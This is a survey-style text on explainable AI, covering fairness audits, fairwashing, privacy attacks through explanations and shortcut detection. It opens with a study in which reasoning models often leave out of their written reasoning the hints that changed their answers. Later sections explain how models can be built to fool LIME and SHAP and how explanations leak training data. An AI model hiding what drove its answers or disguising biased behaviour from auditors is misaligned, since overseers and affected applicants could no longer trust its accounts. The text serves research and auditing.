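A language model can write an explanation of its own answer, but the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its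 written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, but it can expose omissions only of influences that the researchers thought to add, so an explanation that mentions the hint could still leave out something else.

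## Using explanations to check fairness

A faithful explanation of a model may not show whether the model is fair. This is partly because people define fairness in several ways, and a model can be fair by one definition but unfair by another.

### What counts as fair

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, distinguish group fairness, which compares statistics between groups, from individual fairness, which compares the treatment of similar people. Three measures come up most often:

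- Demographic parity means that two groups have the same approval rate, P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B).
- Equalized odds means that they have the same error rates. Among people who would repay, the lender wrongly declines the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it wrongly approves the same share.
- Individual fairness means that similar people get the same decision. Somebody has to decide who counts as similar.

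US anti-discrimination law uses a rough version of demographic parity. If the disadvantaged group's approval rate is less than 80% of the other group's, that is evidence of adverse impact, as Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Among the 18 applicants used earlier, with incomes of $20,000 to $40,000 and debts of $10,000 to $30,000, the lender approves 5 of the 9 in unflagged postcodes and 3 of the 9 in flagged ones. The second approval rate is 60% of the first, so the lender fails the 80% test.

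Fairness measures can conflict. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. A perfect predictor makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails the 80% rule, because the ratio of the two approval rates is 67%.

Computing approval rates or error rates doesn't require an explanation of the model, but error rates require knowing who would have repaid, which a lender never learns about the people it declines. Explanations are more useful for checking individual fairness, because they can show whether a feature counted against an applicant and whether a similar applicant would have got the loan. They can also help find the source of a gap in approval or error rates between groups.

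### Three checks

The simplest check is to look for weight on a protected attribute or a known proxy. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that many use LIME or SHAP for this. For the declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), the postcode had a Shapley value of −1.5 relative to the approved applicant, so a regulator who knows who lives in the flagged postcodes would notice this weight.

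But the regulator can't tell from debt's value of −1.5 that the lender penalizes debt more heavily in some postcodes. Another $10,000 of debt lowers an applicant's score by 2 points in a flagged postcode and by 1 point elsewhere. To find this difference, the regulator has to compare applicants from different postcodes.

In one real example of this check, researchers trained several models to predict whether young offenders would reoffend. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables (facts about a person's past or background that can't change) when these were available. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), which describes this example, calls the explanations essential in revealing the models' bias. The check works best when people have agreed beforehand which features a model may use.

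A flip test changes the attribute, keeps everything else fixed and checks whether the decision changes. Changing the declined applicant's postcode raises the score from 2 to 4, which gets the loan approved. The 18 applicants include nine pairs with the same income and debt but different postcodes, and the decision differs in two of these pairs. In the other seven, the resident of the flagged postcode still gets a lower score, so comparing only the decisions would miss most of the unequal treatment.

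Flipping an applicant's ethnicity would reveal no bias, because the lender's formula doesn't include ethnicity. Deck and colleagues describe a test by Black and co-authors that can avoid this problem. It uses a technique called optimal transport to match members of one group with counterparts in the other, then collects the people whose counterparts get a different decision. A report lists the features that differ most between these people and their counterparts. For the lender, postcode would probably rank high, since minority applicants more often live in flagged postcodes. An ordinary flip test also makes the causal assumption that someone's ethnicity could change while their income and address stayed the same.

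The third check splits a gap between groups into contributions by feature. Suppose majority applicants earn $40,000 on average and minority applicants $35,000, and both owe $20,000 on average. Suppose also that 10% of the majority and 70% of the minority live in flagged postcodes, and that debt doesn't vary with postcode within either group. The average scores are then:

majority: 2 × 4 − 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.8

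minority: 2 × 3.5 − 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.6

Of the 2.2-point gap, income contributes 1.0, postcode 1.2 and debt nothing. Debt gets zero because the two groups owe the same on average. It still affects the gap, because the postcode penalty depends on debt and would disappear if nobody owed anything.

The split doesn't settle whether the 1.0 from income is fair. People may accept it if they think incomes reflect personal choices, but not if they think incomes reflect past discrimination. Deck and colleagues complain that researchers often build the first view into their methods without saying so. The split can also depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues prove that audits using SHAP to look for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated.

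### No weight, but unequal outcomes

A protected attribute can have no weight in a model whose outcomes are very unequal. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested this on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. None of the models used sensitive attributes, so any accurate explanation would have given those attributes zero weight. Yet the approval ratio between a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group and other applicants was well below 80%:

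| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (readable) | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The readable model was still unfair, though its error rates were less unequal than the neural network's. Good borrowers in the marginalised group got a favourable prediction 16.5 percentage points less often than good borrowers in the other group, a gap called the equal-opportunity difference.

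Adversarial debiasing trains a model alongside a second model that tries to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the second succeeds. Reweighing makes some training cases count more than others to weaken the link between group and outcome. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 0.011. Both methods target the gap directly, without an explanation, but they need data on each person's group. A regulator without such data can't compute approval rates by ethnicity, and an explanation that shows the model's weight on postcode may be the best clue available.

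A model that gives weight to a protected attribute isn't necessarily unfair either. Deck and colleagues give the example of predicting success at college from test scores. Richer applicants can afford coaching and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that uses group membership can adjust for this, while one that doesn't may favour the pattern that holds for the majority.

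Removing a sensitive feature may not make a model's decisions fairer. Deck and colleagues cite several articles that propose doing so when a method such as LIME detects that the model relies on that feature. If the lender removed the postcode and retrained the model, it could use the telephone area code instead. The explanation would no longer show the postcode, but approval rates might not change.

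### Making an unfair model look fair

So far we have assumed that the lender is honest. Aïvodji and colleagues define "fairwashing" as promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and researchers have demonstrated several ways to do it.

One way to hide a model's bias is to exploit the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create when they replace features. These inputs often look unlike any real person, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that used only race or sex to decide on inputs that looked real, and a harmless feature on inputs that looked artificial. The explanations came mostly from the artificial inputs, so they described the harmless behaviour.

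They tested this on records of 6,172 defendants with COMPAS scores, on crime data for 1,994 US communities, and on 1,000 German loan applicants. They built separate disguises for LIME and SHAP:

| Data | LIME ranked the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranked the protected attribute first | Decisions that stayed the same under the SHAP disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
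| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME disguise changed no decisions. The disguise worked less well against SHAP, especially when the harmless behaviour depended on two features instead of one. In that case, it stopped race from ranking first for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which makes SHAP spread the credit over several features, including race, when no single feature explains the whole difference in output.

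A second way is to leave the model unchanged and choose a surrogate that makes it look fairer. Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches for short lists of if-then rules, penalizing each list for disagreeing with the black box, for a gap in approval rates and for length. It produces many candidates, and a dishonest company can publish whichever it likes. They tried it on two random forests, one predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year and the other whether defendants would reoffend. For each forest, they chose the list that agreed with it most often among those with at most half its gap.

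| Prediction | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The income surrogate is more worrying, because 91% agreement would satisfy many auditors. A tool that ranks features by importance put sex second for the black box and last for the surrogate. The program could also produce surrogates for individual complaints. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at women whom the income model had rejected and whose neighbourhood in the data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave the same decision and had no gap in that neighbourhood.

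The surrogate tree from earlier also hides the lender's gap, though unintentionally. It ignores the postcode and agrees with the lender on 16 of the 18 applicants, but it approves 4 of the 9 applicants in each kind of postcode, while the lender's approval rates differ by 22 points. When two groups are the same size, every 1% of disagreement between a surrogate and the model can hide up to 2 points of a gap, so high fidelity alone is weak evidence of fairness.

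A lender can also mislead people with true statements, by choosing which counterfactual to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group but tells a rejected applicant only that they would have got the loan with twice the income. The applicant then has no reason to contest the decision as discriminatory.

The best defence against the disguise in Slack and colleagues' experiments is to look at decisions about real people. The undisguised models approved or rejected people by race or sex alone, and the disguise left most of their decisions unchanged, so a table of decisions by group would have exposed them. More realistic artificial inputs should also help, because LIME and SHAP ranked race first again when the program that recognised artificial inputs was inaccurate. Changing LIME's kernel width made no difference. *SHLIME*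 (2025) proposes modifying the explanation method to defend against the attack. Deck and colleagues mention other methods that claim to give a more robust picture of how a model uses sensitive features, but caution that their reliability has yet to be established.

Flattering surrogates are harder to catch. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such surrogates could also justify later decisions about people outside the original group, and that a surrogate made for one black box could work for another. They suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates that agree closely with the model. For the lender, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on two of the 18 applicants can have a gap as small as 0 or as large as 44 points. An auditor who knew this range wouldn't treat a surrogate's gap of zero as evidence that the model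 is fair.

### Whether explanations lead people to fairer decisions

Even when an explanation is accurate, people have to notice the unfairness and respond well to it. Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed four styles of explanation to more than 160 online workers and asked them to judge a model's fairness. People considered some styles inherently less fair, while other styles made them more confident that the model was fair. Different styles also suited different problems. According to Goyal and colleagues' account, explanations of single cases, such as the outcomes of similar people, helped reveal unequal treatment between cases. When people saw how each feature influenced decisions, they were more confident that they understood the model and thought it was fairer. Their prior views about algorithms also affected their reactions.

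Judging a model is different from making decisions with its help. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI gave a recommendation for each biography, and participants earned a bonus for every correct answer. The AI was wrong about six biographies, labelling three women who were professors as teachers and three men who were teachers as professors.

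All three groups saw the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research", and the third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband". The two sets of highlights came from two real models that agreed on all 14 biographies, so the recommendations were equally stereotyped whichever explanation people saw.

Explanations didn't improve accuracy. People were right 59.5% of the time without them, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences weren't significant. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right 57% of the time.

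The explanations did change who was mislabelled, though. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of women professors and 21.9% of men professors as teachers, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, while job-related highlights widened it. People who saw the gendered highlights were more willing to overrule the AI when it labelled a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one, and they labelled more men professors as teachers.

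People rated the model's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when its explanations highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overruled 52% of recommendations, against 31% for those who gave the highest. But people who gave low ratings made more wrong overrides as well as more right ones, in the same proportion. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in overrides between the two kinds of highlight. A company could therefore make people defer to a biased model by choosing one whose explanations highlight only job-related words.

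Goyal and colleagues studied bias that works through a proxy. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a model that predicted on-time repayment for 60% of men and 40% of women. The applicants' financial details were real, but the researchers added a gender or a university to each profile. Some of the universities were women's colleges, which made the model less likely to predict on-time repayment. Some participants saw a chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

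When the chart included gender, people rated the model 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale than people without a chart did. When the chart included the university, the ratings did not differ significantly. Some participants adopted the model's assessment of the colleges. One wrote that a women's college graduate "didn't go to a good college."

Seeing either kind of chart lowered people's approval rate for women, by 13 percentage points when the chart included gender and 7 when it included the university. Approvals of men didn't change significantly. So people who could see that the model was biased still followed it more closely. Their decisions also became more accurate, probably because the researchers had built a link between gender and repayment into the data, so copying the bias helped people predict who would repay.

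The researchers then told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule, and told some of them which universities were women's colleges. Among people who had both pieces of information and a chart, approvals of women rose by 10 points and the model's fairness rating fell by 0.66. But this mostly undid the harm from the charts, as these people's decisions were not significantly more equal than those of people who had neither charts nor warnings.

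The two studies' results seem to conflict on how people respond when an explanation reveals gender bias. Participants overruled the AI more often in the biography study but followed it more often in the loan study. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The word "husband" obviously has nothing to do with being a professor, but a bar marked "gender" in a chart of repayment risk may look like a statistical fact. One participant agreed with an approval because "according to AI, male gender is more likely to complete loan". Both studies used online workers, and professional loan officers with legal training might react differently. Neither study suggests that people can use feature scores to tell which of a model's recommendations are wrong.

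### Critics and defenders

Many researchers have made much stronger claims for explanations than these results support. Deck and colleagues quote a widely cited article's claim that explainability "can be considered as the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". They sorted the claims in the 175 articles they reviewed into seven kinds. Some are claims that explanations bring about fairness in general, and others that explanations help people report unfairness, find its sources or reduce it. The rest are about people's judgements, such as whether explanations make a model seem fairer.

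They argue that the claims are often vague, rest on unstated moral assumptions, or don't match what the methods can do. For example, one claim is that explanations make a model seem fairer, but this could be a sign of failure, because a good explanation of a model that discriminates ought to lower people's opinion of it.

*Explainable AI is Responsible AI* takes the opposite view and concludes from the literature that explanations strongly support fairness. Its best evidence, the models of young offenders, involves developers who wanted to find problems and could retrain the models afterwards, whereas Deck and colleagues' strongest objections concern reports meant to convince somebody else. If an explanation gives weight to a suspicious feature, a developer has something worth investigating, even if another feature later turns out to carry the same information. An auditor learns much less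 from finding no such weight, because other features may act as proxies and the company may have chosen the explanation.

Deck and colleagues also accept explanations as one tool among many. They ask researchers to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method is supposed to produce it, and who benefits. They also note that a fair procedure involves more than the features a model uses. An older account from research on organisations includes consistency, accuracy and the chance to correct mistakes. An explanation may help to expose bias, but somebody has to hear an appeal for a mistake to be corrected.

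### When some groups get worse explanations

Explanations can themselves be unfair if they are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that the fairness of explanations is a separate question from the fairness of a model's decisions. It argues that earlier surveys of fairness covered only whether outcomes are fair, and that earlier surveys of explanation methods covered only how good the explanations are.

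The lender's formula shows how such a difference arises. The best surrogate that adds up separate effects was 2I − 1.3D − 2Z + 0.6, for a population with 30% of applicants in flagged postcodes. Its R² was 97%, but for an applicant who owes $30,000 it was wrong by 0.3 points in an unflagged postcode and by 0.7 in a flagged one. The surrogate's single rate for debt is an average over all applicants, most of whom live in unflagged postcodes. An auditor should therefore calculate fidelity for each group as well as overall.

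Groups can also differ in how much they must do to reverse a decision. If two people each earn $20,000 and owe $10,000, the one in an unflagged postcode needs $5,000 more income to get the loan, and the one in a flagged postcode needs $10,000 more. For the declined applicants among the 18, the smallest total of extra income and repaid debt that would lead to approval averages $8,750 in unflagged postcodes and about $16,700 in flagged ones. Counterfactual explanations can reveal this difference, which approval rates don't show. However, Deck and colleagues cite a warning that developers can manipulate the methods used to find counterfactuals and so hide such differences.

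## Using explanations to check privacy, and the data they leak

Explanations can help people find out whether a model uses private information. They are less useful for checking whether a model reveals its training records, and they can leak private data themselves.

### Private information among the features

An attribution can show that a model uses a feature it shouldn't. Suppose a lender trains a neural network on files that include customer numbers. The network could learn that one number belongs to somebody who defaulted, and a large attribution for that number would be a warning sign.

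Proxies for private data are harder to spot than the data itself. Spending at pharmacies, for example, can indicate an illness, so a model that gives no weight to health records may still use health information.

One way to look for proxies is to try guessing the private fact from the explanations. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer people's race or sex from a model's attributions. The classifier did better than one that used only the model's predictions, and it still worked when the model had never received race or sex as a feature.

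The loan model, f = 2I − D − Z·D, leaks ethnicity in this way. Its derivative with respect to debt is −2 in flagged postcodes and −1 elsewhere. This difference can alert a regulator to the proxy, but it also lets an outsider infer something private about the applicant. Suppose 20% of applicants belong to the minority and, as before, 70% of them live in flagged postcodes, compared with 10% of other applicants. Someone who sees a derivative of −2 can then raise their estimate that the applicant belongs to the minority from 20% to 64%.

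### Tracing a prediction to training examples

To find out what a model has taken from particular people's records, researchers measure how its predictions depend on its training examples. The influence of a training example x on the prediction for a case y is

influence = L(y, model trained without x) − L(y, model trained with x)

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. A positive influence means that x made the prediction better.

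Suppose a lender predicts each town's repayment rate from the share of past borrowers there who repaid. In a village with two past borrowers, one of whom defaulted, the predicted rate is 50%. Without the defaulter's record it would be 100%. In a city where 500 of 1,000 borrowers repaid, removing one defaulter changes the prediction only from 50% to 50.05%. The village prediction reveals an individual's record, because anyone who knows that one borrower repaid can work out that the other didn't.

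Measuring influence exactly requires retraining the model without each example in turn. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating it with influence functions, a technique from statistics:

influence ≈ (1/n) · g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here n is the number of training examples, g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. H is enormous for a large network, so later methods avoid or approximate it. TracIn (2020) compares the two gradients at several points saved during training and adds up the results. TRAK (2023) compresses the gradients with random projections. In 2023, Anthropic researchers estimated influences in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential texts were more often related to the output by theme than by wording.

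An example's influence on its own prediction is a common measure of memorisation. If the model predicts a record correctly only when that record is in the training data, it has memorised the record instead of learning a pattern that covers it. But low influence doesn't rule out memorisation. If a document appears twice in the training data, removing one copy may not change the model's prediction, even if the model can reproduce the text.

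For language models, a more direct test is to prompt the model with the start of a training document and see whether it continues with the original text. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) did this with many random samples per document and recovered some documents word for word. Identifiers leaked about three times as much in code as in prose. In prose, their leakage rose from 4.0% in a model with 410 million parameters to 12.1% in one with 6.9 billion. Maricato recommends reporting which documents leak, because an average over all of them hides the harm to a few.

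Showing people the influential examples as an explanation reveals training data outright. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how often a training record appeared among the most influential examples for its own prediction:

| Training data | Top example shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
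| Diabetic hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Unusual records were often more exposed. When each explanation showed five examples, the explanations revealed 84% of the photographs that contained birds and every patient under ten years old. One exception was Black people in the census data, whose records appeared less often than average (16%). Shokri and colleagues also designed an attack that chooses its queries to avoid examples it has already found. It recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs, but only 4–5% of the patient and census records, which have far fewer features.

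### Why no explanation can confirm differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. For neural networks, the usual procedure is DP-SGD, which caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step.

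Differential privacy limits what any outsider can learn about who was in the data. Suppose an outsider's test for membership wrongly flags 0.1% of the people who weren't in the data. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, the test can correctly flag at most 0.27% of the people who were in it.

The guarantee depends on all the models that the training procedure could have produced, so examining one model can't confirm it. The lender's formula could have come from a private procedure whose noise happened to leave the coefficients at 2, −1 and −1, or from a procedure with no noise, and every gradient, Shapley value and counterfactual would be the same. Confirming the guarantee requires checking the training procedure. An attack that does better than a claimed ε allows is evidence against the claim, but a failed attack doesn't confirm it, because a better attack may exist.

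As Oksuz and colleagues note, an explanation computed only from a differentially private model can't weaken the privacy guarantee for the training data. But methods such as SHAP may also use real people's records as reference cases, and those records need separate protection.

### Telling who was in the training data

In membership inference, an outsider who already has someone's record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This can be harmful if, for example, the training data came from a clinic for one disease.

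Gradients can help because models tend to be more certain about examples they have seen. Training pushes the decision boundary away from those examples, so small changes to them hardly affect the output and their gradients are small. Shokri and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that uses the spread of the explanation's d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, around their mean φ̄:

guess "in the training data" if Σ (φ_i − φ̄)² ≤ τ

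To choose the threshold τ, the outsider trains a similar model on similar data and sees which threshold works best there. Half of the tested records were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The results in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* varied with the dataset:

| Data | Features | Model's accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Did the attack beat guessing? |
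|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchases | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 24 | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models did about as well on new cases as on the ones they were trained on, so an attack had little difference to detect. The photograph models had clearly overfitted, but their gradients varied too much from image to image for an attack to work well.

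An attack using the model's predicted probabilities worked wherever the gradient attack did, and combining the two didn't help. Gradients may therefore add little risk if a service already publishes probabilities, but they matter more if it otherwise returns only a decision.

SmoothGrad and LIME revealed nothing in these tests. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because both methods run the model on artificial inputs, where its behaviour reveals little about the training data. They consider this a flaw in the explanations, because explanations of a model that has memorised its examples should reflect that memorisation.

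Average accuracy can hide serious leaks. An attack that identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses the rest is right only slightly more than half the time. Researchers therefore now report how many members of the training set an attack finds while wrongly flagging very few non-members. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Liu and co-authors that alters the parts of an image that an explanation ranks as important and measures how the model's confidence falls. It found 2.2–3.7% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members, which would be evidence against any claimed ε below about 3. But a version that altered image segments without using an explanation also beat older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

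The distance between an input and its counterfactual can reveal whether the input was in the model's training data. In one test on applications for home-equity credit, an attack based on this distance identified 5.13% of the training examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the other examples. In several tests on other data, the attack performed about as well as guessing.

### Copying a model

Explanations can also reveal the model itself. Suppose an outsider knows that the lender's formula has the form aI + bD + cZD but doesn't know the coefficients. The formula's gradient is (a, b + cZ, cD). For the declined applicant (I=3, D=2, Z=1), the lender's gradient explanation is (2, −2, −2). So a = 2, c = −2/2 = −1, and b = −2 − c = −1. The outsider can work out the whole formula from this one explanation, but would have needed three ordinary scores to do the same.

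The saving is greater for models with more features. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gradient of a linear model is its full list of weights. If the model turns its score into a probability, the outsider needs the gradient and one output. For one such model, which classified handwritten digits from 784 pixels, these two replaced 784 ordinary queries.

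They also give a method for networks with one hidden layer, whose neurons each compute max(0, a weighted sum). The gradient of such a network stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then jumps by that neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weight. The outsider searches along a random line through the input space, finds each jump by repeatedly halving the interval, and records how much the gradient changes. A few more queries determine the signs. For h neurons and d features, this takes on the order of h·log h gradient queries, compared with at least on the order of d·h queries using ordinary outputs.

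For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. A copy of a convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while it needed 1,000 ordinary queries to do the same. For two much larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Using SmoothGrad instead of plain gradients made practically no difference, so an explanation that hides who was in the training data may still let someone copy the model.

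Counterfactuals can also reveal the formula. The declined applicant's closest counterfactual raises income and lowers debt by $5,000 each, so a and b + c must have the same size and opposite signs. If the outsider knows that the threshold is 4, they can work out that a = 2 and b + c = −2. A second counterfactual, for someone in an unflagged postcode, gives b = −1, so c = −1.

Attacks on real data use the same information. Oksuz and colleagues report that one attack on a model of census data used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. A later attack by Khouna and co-authors recovered decision trees exactly from their closest counterfactuals.

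A copied model is mainly a problem for its owner, although it can help outsiders plan attacks on the training data. It can also serve the public, since a regulator who recovered the lender's formula would find the extra penalty on debt in flagged postcodes.

### Reading a person's data from their explanation

An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. Suppose somebody knows the lender's formula and the approved applicant's details (I=4, D=1, Z=0), and finds a letter with the declined applicant's Shapley values: income −2, debt −1.5 and postcode −1.5. The income value is 2(I − 4), so the declined applicant's income is I = 3. The postcode value isn't zero, so the postcode type is Z = 1. When Z = 1, the postcode value is −(1 + D)/2, so the debt is D = 2.

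Oksuz and colleagues report that Luo and co-authors demonstrated a version of this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker sends the service made-up inputs to learn how features relate to Shapley values, then uses another person's explanation to estimate that person's features. Important features were easier to recover. Differentially private training doesn't prevent the attack, because the victim doesn't have to be in the training data.

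### What defences cost

The simplest defence is to add noise to explanations. If the lender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each derivative, an outsider can no longer read off the coefficients. But about one applicant in six from an unflagged postcode would then get an explanation that wrongly shows more debt raising their score. An ordinary applicant gets only one explanation and can't average out the noise, whereas an outsider could cut its standard deviation to 0.1 by averaging 100 explanations.

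Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (*DeepLeak*, 2026) tuned the settings of explanation methods. For methods without settings, they capped extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise. Across 15 methods for explaining image classifiers, these changes cut membership leakage by 46.5–95%, with an average loss of utility of at most 3.3%. However, the researchers measured utility by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, not by how faithful it is to the model, so a method that gave the same attributions for every input would score perfectly.

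The leakage they started from also depends on a strong attacker. A standard attack that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members found only 0.07–0.52% of members. Their stronger attack learned from some of the model's actual training images and from non-members from a different source, so it may have partly learned to tell the sources apart.

Differentially private training offers a formal privacy guarantee, but how much it degrades models and their explanations varies. Liu and co-authors found that DP-SGD weakened their attack but could badly damage both the classifier and its explanations. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reported better results with pretrained image models. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning greatly reduced the success of attacks on attributions and kept accuracy high.

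Neither kind of defence reliably prevents copying. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, small changes to explanations altered a copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Withholding explanations doesn't prevent copying, because anyone who can get scores for altered applications can estimate the gradient one feature at a time. Lenders also have a legal duty to explain their decisions. Limits on the number of queries slow an attacker down, but one person can use several accounts. To protect the people its explanations describe, a company has to treat each explanation as personal data and restrict who can read it.

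Few researchers have studied how much data the explanations of language models leak, and Oksuz and colleagues found little mature work on text. Systems that trace answers to training documents, as Steerling-8B's design allows, deserve particular attention because they could expose those documents, as influence functions exposed hospital records.

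## Using explanations to check robustness

A model can fail to be robust in two ways. It may rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in real use, or its output may flip when the input changes slightly. Suppose the lender flagged its postcodes after a factory closed and many residents fell behind on their loans. If the factory reopens, the postcode stops predicting default, but the formula f = 2I − D − Z·D still penalises residents. The formula hardly reacts to tiny changes, since another $100 of debt never lowers a score by more than 0.02.

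Testing a model on data from the same source as its training data can't reveal a shortcut, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on words like "Posting". Researchers have therefore tried to use explanations to find shortcuts.

### Snow, source tags and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

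| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible basis | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of the change may come from looking at the photographs a second time, because no group looked at them again without explanations. The students also never judged a good classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would have lowered their trust in one too.

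In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to compare two classifiers that both did well on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. For a picture of a horse, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the heatmap of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Researchers call reliance on such shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

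Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar heatmaps into clusters, so a person only has to inspect the clusters. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters: a horse and rider, hurdles and other riding scenery, a tag in upright pictures, and a tag in wide ones. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the borders to make the pictures square.

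Clustering doesn't test whether a pattern could be due to chance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance for several models, and testing statistically whether the rankings differ across the whole dataset.

Shortcuts are a particular danger in medicine. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks in the same way as several published systems that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images, mostly from publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital's collection of 112,120. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The networks did well on new X-rays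 from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted the markers that label the body's left or right side. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray by about a million, a larger effect than almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches.

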